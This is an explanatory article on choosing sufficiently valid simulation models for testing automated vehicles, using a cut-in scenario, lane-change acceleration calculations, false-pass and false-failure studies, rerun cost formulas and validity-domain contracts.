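In the cut-in, a car travelling at 130 km/h starts to move in front of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 120 km/h, at a gap of 20 m. Steimle and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle will brake slightly to let the gap grow and will hardly steer. The testers therefore need a vehicle model that is accurate for gentle braking and almost no lateral acceleration. The hardware-in-the-loop bench has a single-track model with linear tyres and a double-track model with nonlinear tyres.

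| | Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Required, if the ego vehicle brakes slightly | −2 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Single-track model valid | −6 to 6 | −3 to 3 |
| Double-track model valid | −8 to 8 | −8 to 8 |
| Required after the first run | −2 to 0.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |

Steimle and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the method, and they are not measured limits of real models. Both models and the test vehicle on the proving ground cover the first row by a wide margin. The testers use the configuration with the single-track model because it is the cheapest of the three.

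During the run, the ego vehicle changes lanes instead of braking in its lane, and its lateral acceleration peaks at 3.5 m/s². The single-track model is sufficiently valid only up to 3 m/s², so the manoeuvre falls outside the model's validity domain. One element used outside its validity domain makes the whole configuration, and therefore the result, insufficiently valid. The testers discard the result whether the vehicle passed or failed.

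The testers now expect a lane change, so they widen the lateral acceleration requirement to ±3.5 m/s² and choose again. The single-track model no longer meets the requirement, but the double-track model does and is cheaper than the test vehicle, so they rerun the test case with it. This time no element leaves its validity domain, and they can use the result. If the bench had no double-track model, they would have had to take the test vehicle to the proving ground.

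The testers based the new requirement on 3.5 m/s², a figure they had just declared unreliable because the single-track model produced it outside its validity domain. This does no harm in the example, because the double-track model is valid up to 8 m/s². With a replacement valid only up to 3.6 m/s², the second run might well fail the check too.

The ego vehicle is also still free to choose its manoeuvre in the rerun, and if the situation is close to the point where it switches from one manoeuvre to another, it may brake the second time. That result would be usable, because the double-track model covers braking as well, but the testers would still have no usable result for the lane change.

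Listing longitudinal and lateral limits separately can also allow combinations that are physically impossible, because tyres share their grip between braking and cornering. On a dry road with $\mu = 1$, the combined acceleration $\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2}$ of an ordinary car cannot exceed about 9.8 m/s². Taken literally, the double-track model's ranges allow 8 m/s² in both directions at once, which comes to 11.3 m/s². An automated vehicle that brakes and swerves at the same time can enter the part of the domain where both accelerations are high, so testers would do better to specify which combinations a model covers.

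### How quick a lane change has to be

To see how brisk a lane change at 3.5 m/s² is, suppose that the lateral acceleration follows one full sine wave over a time $T$. The first half of the wave pushes the car sideways and the second half brings its sideways motion to a stop:

$$a(t) = A \sin\frac{2\pi t}{T}.$$

Integrating twice, with no sideways motion at the start, gives the distance moved to the side:

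$$y(t) = \frac{AT}{2\pi}\left(t - \frac{T}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right).$$

At $t = T$ the sine is zero, so the car has moved $AT^2/2\pi$. If this has to equal the width $w$ of the shift, the peak lateral acceleration is

$$A = \frac{2\pi w}{T^2}.$$

A typical motorway lane is about 3.5 m wide. A sideways shift of 3.5 m in 2.5 seconds gives a peak lateral acceleration of $2\pi \times 3.5 / 6.25 \approx 3.5$ m/s², the same as in the example.

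| Duration of the lane change | Peak lateral acceleration | Single-track model (±3 m/s²) | Double-track model (±8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0.6 m/s² | Inside | Inside |
| 4 s | 1.4 m/s² | Inside | Inside |
| 3 s | 2.4 m/s² | Inside | Inside |
| 2.5 s | 3.5 m/s² | Outside | Inside |
| 1.6 s | 8.6 m/s² | Outside | Outside |

A lane change exceeds the single-track model's limit if it takes less than about 2.7 seconds, and it stays within the original requirement of ±0.5 m/s² only if it takes more than 6.6 seconds. Between those two durations, the manoeuvre is unexpected but the result is still sufficiently valid as far as the vehicle model is concerned, so an unexpected manoeuvre is not in itself a reason to discard a run.

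The peak is inversely proportional to the square of the duration, so halving the duration quadruples the peak. The car's forward speed does not affect the peak, because a faster car covers more road in the same time and can follow a longer, gentler curve. At 120 km/h, the car travels 83 m in 2.5 seconds.

The limit of 2.7 seconds assumes that the lateral acceleration follows a sine wave. If the car accelerated sideways at a constant rate for half the manoeuvre and at the opposite rate for the other half, the peak would be $4w/T^2$, or 2.2 m/s² for the same 2.5 seconds, and the single-track model would stay inside its domain. No real car can reverse its lateral acceleration instantly, but the comparison shows that testers need the recorded acceleration as well as the duration to judge whether the model applies.

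### Other models that a lane change affects

In the example, Steimle and colleagues assume for simplicity that the lane change alters only what the testers need from the vehicle model. This assumption is doubtful in a real test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality and divides a test set-up into six components: the scenario (meaning the road and the weather), the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation (including the car's motion), and the control hardware and software. A lane change can make new demands on at least the first five.

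To brake behind the other car, the ego vehicle relies mainly on its forward radar and camera. Before it moves over, it also has to detect vehicles beside and behind it. Testers who expected braking may have used a careful model of the front radar but a crude model of the rear radar that reports every vehicle's exact position. The crude model leaves out the errors of a real radar, which can miss a motorcycle or misjudge the speed of a car approaching from behind.

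The adjacent lane may also be inaccurate if nobody expected the ego vehicle to drive there. Its surface may have the same grip as the first lane when the real adjacent lane is wet. Its markings may be too clean, which makes it unrealistically easy for software to work out the vehicle's position from them.

When the ego vehicle unexpectedly changes lanes, the test scenario may represent traffic from behind inadequately in two ways. The testers may have left this traffic out because a car approaching in the left-hand lane does not matter if the ego vehicle stays in the right-hand one. The ego vehicle then changes lanes on an empty road, and the test does not show whether it would have waited for a gap. This can happen even if every model stays within its validity domain, because the scenario lacks the traffic needed to test the lane change. Alternatively, the testers may have included such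 a car but moved it along a fixed path. Most drivers would brake if the ego vehicle pulled out in front of them, but this car will not, so the two may collide.

An unexpected manoeuvre can also make delays between connected models matter more. In the sinusoidal lane change, the car's sideways speed peaks at $2w/T$, which is 2.8 m/s for $w$ = 3.5 m and $T$ = 2.5 seconds. If one model receives the car's position 50 milliseconds late, it misplaces the car sideways by up to 14 cm. The same delay causes no sideways error when the car brakes in a straight line.

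Engineers have some accepted ways of measuring the accuracy of vehicle models, so testers may have a limit, such as ±3 m/s², to compare with. Steimle and colleagues point out that most other kinds of model, including sensor models, had no such measures when they wrote, so experts had to judge instead. They add that, strictly speaking, an automated procedure would have to class every model without an objectively determined validity domain as insufficiently valid. Physical stand-ins raise the same problem. The older car that carries the new control unit on the proving ground may brake much like the new model but lean or steer differently in a swerve.

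### An invalid result and a wrong one

A test result is invalid if testers have no adequate grounds for relying on it, and wrong if the real vehicle would have got the opposite verdict. People worry about invalid results mainly because they may be wrong, but an invalid result can also be correct. For example, a kitchen scale rated up to 5 kg may well show the right weight for a 6 kg bag of flour, even though the cook has no good reason to trust the reading.

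Braun and colleagues make the difference precise by treating a validity domain as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the operating conditions are inside the domain (the assumption), then the model reaches a stated accuracy (the guarantee). When the assumption is false, the contract no longer guarantees that accuracy, though the model may still reach it.

In the cut-in, the verdict depends on the ego vehicle's smallest distance to any other object. Call this distance $d_{\text{sim}}$ in the simulation and $d$ in an identical real run. Suppose that inside the validity domain

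$$|d_{\text{sim}} - d| \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 m and the simulated car passes with 2 m to spare, the real distance is at least 1.5 m, and the pass is safe to use. If it passes with 0.3 m to spare, the real car might have hit something, so the result is inconclusive, though still valid because no model left its domain. Braun and colleagues suggest setting the accuracy requirement so that the verdict is the same for every value the guarantee allows. A valid result can still be wrong if the judgement behind $\varepsilon$ was mistaken.

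No one has established an $\varepsilon$ outside the domain. A pass with 2 m to spare is probably right, but that judgement now rests on an engineer's impression of that one run. A run that left the domain may still point to a fault worth looking for with a better model, but it cannot serve as evidence that the vehicle is safe.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against treating any discrepancy between simulation and reality as proof of a wrong verdict. A driving system may behave on a visibly artificial simulated road exactly as it would on a real one. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with the vehicle's behaviour, and even those do not necessarily show that one caused the other. There is therefore little evidence on how often an inaccurate model changes a verdict.

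### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when a vehicle passes in simulation but would fail in reality. The linear tyre model can cause one. Suppose that in the 2.5-second lane change the real tyres deliver 10% less lateral acceleration than the simulated ones throughout. The distance moved sideways is proportional to the acceleration, so after 2.5 seconds the real car has moved 3.15 m, which is 35 cm less than the simulated car. If the simulated car cleared the corner of another vehicle by 20 cm, the real one would have hit it. The driving software would probably detect the shortfall and steer more, but more steering adds little force when the tyres are close to their limit.

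Results from a racing car at Monza offer some support for this. Almost all the models that Sagmeister and colleagues tried tended to predict smaller deviations from the intended path than the real car had. If a test had required the car to stay within a set distance of the path, and that distance lay between the simulated and real deviations, the simulation would have given a false pass. The real deviation was measured on only one lap, and the researchers suspect that wind or a dirty patch of road contributed to it, so this is not enough to conclude that simple models always make the vehicle look better than it is.

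They can also cause false failures, in which a vehicle fails in simulation but would pass in reality. A simulated car with linear tyres responds more sharply to large steering movements than the real car does. Steering software tuned for the real car may therefore make the simulated one overshoot the adjacent lane and hit a barrier that the real car would have missed. In the Monza study, the only model that did not tend to underestimate the deviation was the one with 10% less tyre grip, so testers who reduce the grip to be on the safe side should expect some false failures. A rear radar model used outside its validity domain could cause either error. It might miss an approaching car, or report one that is not there, so that the software breaks off a safe lane change halfway through.

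In each of these cases, feedback between the vehicle and its surroundings can magnify the error. If a car has moved 35 cm less than it should have, it detects a different gap, so the software may select a different manoeuvre. By the end of the run, the simulated and real vehicles may be in different lanes.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios twice, once in a simple simulator and once in a detailed one. The simple simulators are 1.8 to 4 times faster. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner tested with lane changes on a motorway. Nearly all the matching results were passes. When the results differed, the system had usually passed in the simple simulator but failed in the detailed one.

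In a cut-in test, Autoware Mini failed if it came within half a second of a collision. A search program looking for failures made six runs of two and a half hours in the simple simulator, trying about 600 scenarios per run. It found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. The same search in the detailed simulator tried only about 320 scenarios per run but found 129 failures on average.

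This comparison is between two simulators, so the "missed" failures are not necessarily failures of a real car. The vehicle model also can't account for all of them. The simple simulator for Autoware Mini uses a bicycle model, but it also gives the driving system the exact positions of obstacles, whereas in the detailed simulator the system has to find them with a simulated laser scanner. Still, Sorokin and colleagues consider a missed failure the more serious of the two errors. Engineers usually investigate a failure, so they have a fair chance of discovering that it was false, but they have much less reason to look again at a pass.

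## Why not model every contingency from the start?

Testers could prevent many invalid results by listing everything the ego vehicle might do, including extreme manoeuvres, and choosing models that are sufficiently valid for all of it. If a car cuts in, for example, they would not assume that the ego vehicle will brake. Steimle and colleagues consider this idea in a footnote. They accept that it would reduce the problem, as far as the contingencies can be foreseen, but object that it conflicts with the rule that models should be no more detailed than necessary for efficient simulation.

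The footnote does not specify how much extra detail the contingencies would require. One better model may be enough for the car's motion, but the detail needed for sensors and traffic is much harder to estimate.

### The rule against unnecessary detail

Steimle and colleagues take the rule from a 2011 paper by Klemmer and colleagues on vehicle simulation models, but the idea is nearly as old as computer simulation. Page, Thompson and Koehler (2021), in *Sic Semper Simulation*, quote Conway and colleagues, who wrote in 1959 that an investigator has to decide how much departure from reality to tolerate for the sake of simplicity and economy. Conway and colleagues also saw that this assumes the investigator already knows enough about the system to tell which of its features are irrelevant. With open behaviour, testers lack part of that knowledge. Whether the tyres' limit of grip matters in the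 cut-in depends on how hard the ego vehicle will corner, which they learn only from the run.

Steimle and colleagues also borrow the term "reality of interest" from NASA, for the attributes of the real thing that a model's developers or users consider relevant to their purpose. NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls the simplifying step "abstraction" and adds that every abstraction carries the assumption that it does not significantly affect the model's intended uses. For a linear tyre model, that assumption holds if the ego vehicle brakes gently but fails if the vehicle swerves. Other fields have the same difficulty. Page and colleagues cite work on computer networks in which common simplifications were accurate for light traffic but overestimated performance by as much as 50% under heavy loads.

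*Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Balci, 1998) lists fifteen principles for checking simulations, one of which is that a model is credible only for the conditions for which it has been checked. *Principles of Verification, Validation, Quality Assurance, and Certification of M&S Applications*, also by Balci, gives the example of a model that finds the best traffic-light timing for a junction in the evening rush hour. Nobody can assume that the model is accurate for the morning rush hour. By the same principle, testers who add a swerve to the list of contingencies have to check their vehicle model for swerves.

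The reasons for leaving detail out are mostly practical. Law (2022) points out in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* that the most valid model is not necessarily the most cost-effective, because the data needed to improve a model can be expensive and may not lead to better decisions. Law (2025) adds in *Secrets of Successful Simulation Studies* that unnecessary detail can slow a model down, make a project miss its deadline, or obscure the factors that matter. Page and colleagues mention that complicated models take work to maintain and are difficult to validate when people struggle to understand them.

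Law advises modellers to start with a simple model and add detail as needed. The eight-step procedure applies much the same idea to each test case. But Law also says a model may need more detail than accuracy requires, because people have to believe it. In a study of a pet-food factory, his team at first modelled one production line very simply. The machine operators objected that the line was far more complicated, and the team added breakdowns and competition for equipment, partly because the company would otherwise have ignored the results.

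Adding a contingency to a model after it causes a surprise does nothing to prevent the next surprise. Page and colleagues illustrate this with the proverb in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, which seems to count against the rule because it implies that the model needs nails. They imagine a consultant who models the kingdom down to its horseshoes, but the kingdom falls because a horse had no oats. He adds the diet of horses, and then a rider falls ill with vertigo. He adds diseases, and the army wins its battle, but the kingdom collapses because it can no longer raise taxes. Testers who try to list everything an automated vehicle might do are in a similar position, which is presumably why Steimle and colleagues claim only that a longer list would reduce the problem.

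### How many courses there are

Slow models are a serious drawback for automated driving because there are so many test cases. The figure of $10^{31}$ that Steimle and colleagues quote comes from Amersbach's *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020). They also quote a higher figure, $1.8 \times 10^{37}$, which Baumann and colleagues calculated for an overtaking assistant. For the cut-in alone, Weber, Frerichs and Eberle give about $8 \times 10^{23}$ concrete scenarios in *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*. These numbers come from multiplying together the number of possible values for each parameter, so thirty-one parameters with ten values each give $10^{31}$.

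Amersbach reduces the number of test cases by dividing the driving function into layers and testing each layer only with the parameters that affect it. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Functional decomposition*, estimated from a few example scenarios that this removes 95 to 99% of the test cases. Amersbach likewise puts the reduction at up to two orders of magnitude. Yet Steimle and colleagues quote a reduced figure of $1.2 \times 10^8$, almost 23 orders of magnitude below $10^{31}$, so dividing the function into layers can explain only a small part of the drop. The rest presumably comes from testing a much smaller share of the combinations. Amersbach stresses that the count depends strongly on the required coverage and on how finely testers divide each parameter's range. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* proposes setting the coverage by working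 out how many scenarios correspond to the distance a vehicle would otherwise have to drive.

All these figures count test setups, and with open behaviour each setup can lead to many courses of events. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches four decision points during a run and can carry on, brake or change lanes at each. That gives $3^4 = 81$ courses. If two other road users have the same choices, there are $81^3 = 531{,}441$. Over $1.2 \times 10^8$ test cases, this comes to about $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ courses, so nobody could choose models for each one separately. Differences in how hard the vehicles brake or how quickly they change lanes would add still more.

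### Covering the extremes

Fortunately, nobody has to. A vehicle model needs to be accurate for the accelerations that occur, whichever course produces them. If $R_i$ is the required validity domain for course $i$, testers need one model whose validity domain $D$ contains them all:

$$R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_{81} \subseteq D.$$

The envelope is the outer boundary of the combined set. Suppose carrying on requires longitudinal and lateral accelerations between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², braking requires up to 6 m/s² of deceleration, and a lane change requires lateral accelerations up to 3.5 m/s². Then all 81 courses fit between −6 and 0.5 m/s² longitudinally and between −3.5 and 3.5 m/s² laterally. The double-track model in the cut-in example easily covers this range. A fifth decision point with the same three options would triple the number of courses to 243 but leave the envelope unchanged.

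Testers can find an envelope for a car's motion without listing any manoeuvres, because the tyres' grip limits the combined acceleration. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, a typical value for dry asphalt, the limit is $\mu g = 0.9 \times 9.81 \approx 8.8$ m/s². A vehicle model that is accurate everywhere within this limit covers braking, swerving and any mixture of the two. Modelling every contingency is therefore possible in this one respect, and the argument in the footnote is weaker than it looks.

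The double-track model in the example, however, is sufficiently valid only up to 8 m/s² in each direction, so an emergency stop at 8.8 m/s² would leave its validity domain. The uncovered range is narrow, but a vehicle is most likely to enter it in an emergency, when the result matters most. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the vehicle could reach only 5.9 m/s², so the same model would cover every possible acceleration, provided that its ranges also hold on a wet surface.

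If the testers insisted on the full envelope for a dry road, neither vehicle model on the hardware-in-the-loop bench would qualify, and they would have to take every such test to the proving ground. They could commission a better model, but its developers would have to show that it is accurate near the limit of grip, which requires measurements from cars driven that hard. Plausible output there would not be enough. NASA distinguishes a model's domain of validation, where its output agrees well with reality or another accepted reference, from the wider limits within which it still runs. A linear tyre model, for example, can compute a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary road tyres can produce.

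Braun and colleagues express the same demand in terms of contracts. A test case has a contract too, in which $A_{\text{test}}$ is the set of operating conditions it may involve and $G_{\text{test}}$ is the set of outputs accurate enough for its purpose. If the models together have the contract $(A_{\text{model}}, G_{\text{model}})$, they are suitable when

$$A_{\text{model}} \supseteq A_{\text{test}} \quad \text{and} \quad G_{\text{model}} \subseteq G_{\text{test}}.$$

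The models must cover all the test's conditions and be at least as accurate as the test requires. Every contingency testers add makes $A_{\text{test}}$ larger, so fewer models qualify. Braun and colleagues warn that such calculations become computationally demanding when the conditions have many dimensions. Speed, friction, tyre temperature and road slope could each be one.

An envelope of accelerations also does not account for what happened earlier in the run. Brakes lose some of their force when they get hot, so a course with four emergency stops can require more of a model than a course with one, even if the deceleration is the same each time. Tyre friction limits the accelerations a vehicle model has to cover, but no similar physical limit applies to the other models in the simulation. A rear radar model would have to cover every kind of vehicle that might approach from behind, in any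 weather, and anything its driver might decide to do.

### When a possible rerun is worth the risk

For the vehicle model at least, testers have a real choice between paying for the detailed model every time and starting with the simple one. Steimle and colleagues propose a way to calculate the costs. Each element $e$ of a test bench configuration gets a cost $K_{e,c}$ for each criterion $c$. The criteria have weights $a_c$ that add up to 1, and the configuration's cost is the sum over all its elements:

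$$K_e = \sum_c a_c K_{e,c}, \qquad K = \sum_e K_e.$$

In the cut-in example, the criteria are time and the expense of running the test, weighted equally. Steimle and colleagues assign each configuration an overall cost by expert judgement rather than detailed calculation. The bench with the single-track model scores 3. With the double-track model it scores 4, because the simulation takes more computing time and energy. The test vehicle scores 8, because it needs a lot of preparation and is relatively expensive to run.

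The procedure compares only the cost of the next run and ignores the chance of having to repeat it. To include that chance, let $c_s$ be the cost of a run with the simple configuration and $c_d$ the cost with the detailed one. Let $p$ be the probability that the simple run leaves a validity domain. Testers who start with the simple configuration pay $c_s + p\,c_d$ on average, and those who go straight to the detailed one pay $c_d$. Starting simple is cheaper if

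$$c_s + p\,c_d < c_d, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{c_d - c_s}{c_d}.$$

For the single-track model against the double-track model, the break-even point is $(4-3)/4 = 1/4$. Against the test vehicle it is $(8-3)/8 = 5/8$.

| Probability of a rerun | Single-track first, double-track if needed | Double-track at once | Single-track first, test vehicle if needed | Test vehicle at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
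| 10% | 3.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 70% | 5.8 | 4 | 8.6 | 8 |

The fewer resources the detailed configuration needs, the less risk is worth taking. An unexpected manoeuvre does not always count towards $p$, because a gentle lane change can stay within the single-track model's domain. Suppose that the invented planner, which chooses between braking and changing lanes according to the gap ahead, always changes lanes too briskly for the single-track model. At a gap of 52 m it changes lanes in 20% of runs, so starting with the single-track model is just about worthwhile. At 50 m it does so in 88% of runs, so it is better to use the double-track model from the start.

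Sometimes the double-track model will leave its domain as well, and testers will need the test vehicle. Let $q$ be the probability of this, and assume that the vehicle repeats its manoeuvre in each rerun. Anything outside the double-track model's domain is also outside the single-track model's, so the average cost is $3 + 4p + 8q$ when starting with the single-track model and $4 + 8q$ when starting with the double-track model. Both include $8q$, so the break-even point stays at $p = 1/4$. If $p$ is 20% and $q$ is 1%, starting with the single-track model costs 3.88 on average, less than half the cost of using the test vehicle from the start because no model covers the full envelope.

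These results assume that the effort each model requires can be added up, which may not be true in practice. Steimle and colleagues do not explain the scale behind their values, so a 4 need not mean a third more effort than a 3. Models that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, and a hardware-in-the-loop bench has to run in real time whichever model it uses. If the double-track model's true value were 3.3, the break-even point would drop to 9%, and starting with the simple model would seldom be worthwhile.

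So far, checking whether a run left a validity domain has cost nothing. Suppose that it costs $k$ per run. If both configurations need the check, starting simple is cheaper when

$$c_s + k + p\,(c_d + k) < c_d + k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{c_d - c_s}{c_d + k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the break-even points fall only slightly, from 1/4 to 1/5 and from 5/8 to 5/9. But if the detailed configuration covers the whole envelope and therefore needs no check, the condition becomes

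$$p < \frac{c_d - c_s - k}{c_d}.$$

With $k = 1$ and the costs of 3 and 4, this is zero, so starting with the simple model is never better. Being able to skip the check may be the best reason to build a model that covers every contingency.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every time a model leaves its validity domain. If they do not, they accept a result they should have discarded, and the formula does not account for the consequences. According to Balci, rejecting a credible result raises the cost of the project, whereas accepting one that is not credible can be catastrophic.

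### Why a more detailed model can still be wrong

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. A linear tyre model needs one number, the stiffness $C_\alpha$, and the magic formula needs four. A double-track model also needs others, such as the height of the centre of gravity and the stiffness of the suspension. Engineers have to measure or estimate all of these, and some change as tyres wear or passengers get in. With enough adjustable numbers, they can make a model reproduce a set of recorded braking manoeuvres almost perfectly and still have little idea how it will perform in a swerve. Page and colleagues describe this danger as overfitting a model to a specific scenario, and it is a particular problem when the vehicle is free to leave the scenario the testers had in mind.

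Adding detail to one part of a model can make the overall result worse. Page and colleagues cite a study of simulated weapons by Meyer and colleagues, who combined detailed estimates of kill probability with a coarse terrain model. The combination overestimated how effective the weapons were. Combining a precise tyre model with a single rough friction value for the whole road could mislead testers in a similar way.

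More detail often means more separate models, which have to exchange data. Four models can have six pairwise connections, and eight can have 28. Steimle and colleagues know of no metric for predicting the effects of coupling, so testers may have to validate the whole configuration again. One of Balci's principles is that successful tests of every part do not establish that the whole is credible. For example, if each of five models can add a 10 cm error to the distance between two cars, the total error can reach 50 cm even though each model is within its tolerance. Feedback between the models could increase the error further.

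Testers may not be able to tell how much they gain by adding detail to a sensor model. A radar model that simulates reflections may well have a wider validity domain than one that only reports where every vehicle is, but nobody can say how much wider without an accepted measure of validity.

### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

Testers can also vary the level of detail from one test case to the next, using the simpler simulator where its verdict is likely to be right. This is difficult because they have to choose the simulator before the run. In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, to make this choice.

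They first run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each one according to whether the two verdicts agree. The classifier then learns to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's parameters alone. For a test in which a pedestrian crosses the road, these are the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. A new scenario runs in the simpler simulator if the estimated probability is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. A search program uses the results to create more dangerous scenarios, and the cycle repeats. The classifier only has to predict whether the choice of simulator is likely to change the verdict, not what the vehicle will do.

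Sorokin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One used only the detailed simulator. The other used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a test directly, and ran the detailed simulator only when the prediction was too uncertain. The table gives the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed per search.

| Test | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | Switching simulators |
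|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (2.5 hours) | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (6 hours) | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Switching between simulators found the most failures in all three tests and used 31% fewer detailed runs than the searches that used only the detailed simulator. But about 62% of its runs still took place in the detailed simulator, so the less detailed one was far from a general replacement. Collecting the training data for the driving system Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate, including its own training.

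It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the classifier. Sorokin and colleagues compared the full method with a version that chose the simulator at random. The full method did better, by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for the motion planner FrenetiX, and they conclude that the gains come from learning where detail is worthwhile. But if the 22% applies to the average in the table, choosing at random would have found about 36 failures in the lane-change test, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the improvement in that test therefore seems to come from mixing a fast simulator with a slow one.

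By the break-even formula, starting with a faster simulator saves time on average if the probability of a rerun is below 44% for a simulator that is 1.8 times faster, or below 75% for one that is 4 times faster. SimFusion has a much stricter threshold, using the faster simulator only when the estimated probability of disagreement is below 20%. The stricter threshold makes sense because SimFusion accepts a pass in the faster simulator without further checks, whereas the formula holds only if testers catch and repeat every unusable run.

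The simpler simulator still missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of its passed scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test. The search deliberately moves towards dangerous scenarios, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary set of test cases. Engineers who are hunting for faults may reasonably accept missing some of them because they find so many others, but a manufacturer that wants to present the passes as evidence of safety can't.

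## How can testers tell whether a run stayed valid?

Testers can use a result as evidence only if no model left its validity domain during the run. Checking this is step 7 of the eight-step method, and Steimle and colleagues let testers do it either while the test case is running or afterwards from recorded data. Both ways use the same comparison, which goes through every time step and every model:

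```
result_valid = true
for each time step t:
    for each model m in the test bench configuration:
        x = operating conditions of m at time t
        if x is missing from the data:
            note (t, m, "unknown");  result_valid = false
        else if x lies outside the validity domain of m:
            note (t, m, x);  result_valid = false
            # during a run: stop here, or change to a model that covers x
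use the verdict only if result_valid is true
```

The rule for missing data is deliberately strict. If nobody recorded how wet the road was, testers cannot show that a model for dry roads was suitable. The comparisons require very little computation. A 12-second run with 100 time steps per second and six models, each with four limits, needs 28,800 comparisons. Obtaining correct limits and operating conditions is much harder.

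### During the run or afterwards

In the cut-in, the ego vehicle changes lanes in 2.5 seconds with a peak lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s². If the acceleration follows a sine wave, it passes the single-track model's limit of 3 m/s² after 0.41 seconds. A program that checks the limit during the run can stop the simulation at that moment. This saves little computing time in a run of a few seconds, but nearly all of it in a half-hour motorway drive that leaves a validity domain in the second minute. But the testers need the peak acceleration to choose a better model, and if the run stops at 0.41 seconds, they know only that the peak is above 3 m/s².

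The program could also replace the model and carry on. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* describes such a switch inside a vehicle's controller, which has to predict where the surrounding cars will go. Two simple models assume that those cars stay in their lanes, and a third, which needs much more computation, simulates each car's decisions. The simple models are suitable only while the car ahead is not indicating. In the simulated example, the ego vehicle changed lanes when the car ahead was not indicating and stayed in its lane when that car was indicating. The designers arranged the models in a decision tree beforehand so that choosing one during the drive takes little time.

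On a test bench, switching from a single-track to a double-track model in the middle of a swerve is harder. The double-track model needs starting values that the single-track model never computed, such as the load on each wheel. If the bench includes a real control unit, the switch also has to happen in real time.

Testers who check validity afterwards have to complete the whole run first, but they learn the peak value, can filter out measurement noise, and can recheck old recordings when someone revises a validity domain. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes such a check for Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers modified Autoware's steering controller to output the data the check needs. After each simulation, a script aligns two logs by their time stamps and searches for steps that violate the monitored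 conditions. The script is light enough to run during the simulation as well.

Testers can check a run from recorded data only if the right quantities were recorded often enough. In the cut-in, the lateral acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² for 0.43 seconds in each direction. A log with one entry per second would miss both periods in about a third of runs.

### Validity domains as contracts

To automate the check, someone has to write each validity domain in a form that a computer can evaluate. Braun and colleagues do this with their contracts, an idea from software engineering. A run, in this theory, is the complete record of how all the variables change over time. In a model's contract $(A, G)$, the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are both sets of runs. If $B$ is the set of runs that the model can produce, the model satisfies its contract when

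$$A \cap B \subseteq G.$$

The assumption may restrict only the model's inputs, which come from its environment. This is awkward for the cut-in, because the limits of ±3 and ±8 m/s² are limits on lateral acceleration, which a vehicle model computes itself. Testers can translate them into steering angles. A car with wheelbase $L$ that turns its front wheels by a small angle $\delta$, in radians, follows a circle with a radius of about $L/\delta$. At speed $v$, its lateral acceleration is therefore

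$$a \approx \frac{v^2 \delta}{L}.$$

This is only a rough guide because it ignores the tyres' slip angles. At a steady 120 km/h and a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to a front-wheel angle of 0.43°, and 8 m/s² to 1.16°. The contracts below use these angles, with invented accuracies, and include a model of the steering actuator, the motor that turns the wheels when the driving software commands an angle.

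| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Steering actuator model, $C_1$ | Commanded angle up to 2° | Front wheels within 0.02° of the command |
| Single-track model, $C_{2a}$ | Front-wheel angle up to 0.43° | Car's position correct to 0.3 m |
| Double-track model, $C_{2b}$ | Front-wheel angle up to 1.16° | Car's position correct to 0.3 m |
| Test case with expected braking, $C_{tc}$ | Commanded angle up to 0.07° | Car's position correct to 0.5 m |

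Before testers combine two models, they check that the connections match. If the actuator model outputs degrees, the vehicle model must not expect radians, and each variable must have at most one source. Parallel composition then turns the two contracts into one for the whole simulation:

$$C_1 \otimes C_2 = (A_{12}, G_{12}), \quad \text{where } G_{12} = G_1 \cap G_2 \text{ and } A_{12} = \neg G_{12} \cup (A_1 \cap A_2).$$

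In this formula and the next, each guarantee has the form $G \cup \neg A$, which means "if the assumption holds, the output is accurate". The combined guarantee requires both guarantees to hold. The combined assumption is weaker than the two assumptions together, because one model's guarantee can ensure part of what the other model assumes. For instance, the single-track model assumes front-wheel angles of at most 0.43°. If the software never commands more than 0.41°, the actuator model's guarantee ensures that the wheel angles stay within that limit.

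The combined contract refines the test case's contract if it meets the earlier conditions for suitability (assumptions no stronger than the test case's, guarantees no weaker). If the ego vehicle brakes as expected, the software commands at most 0.07° and the wheels turn by at most 0.09°, well inside both validity domains. A position error of 0.3 m is also within the permitted 0.5 m, so both vehicle models qualify.

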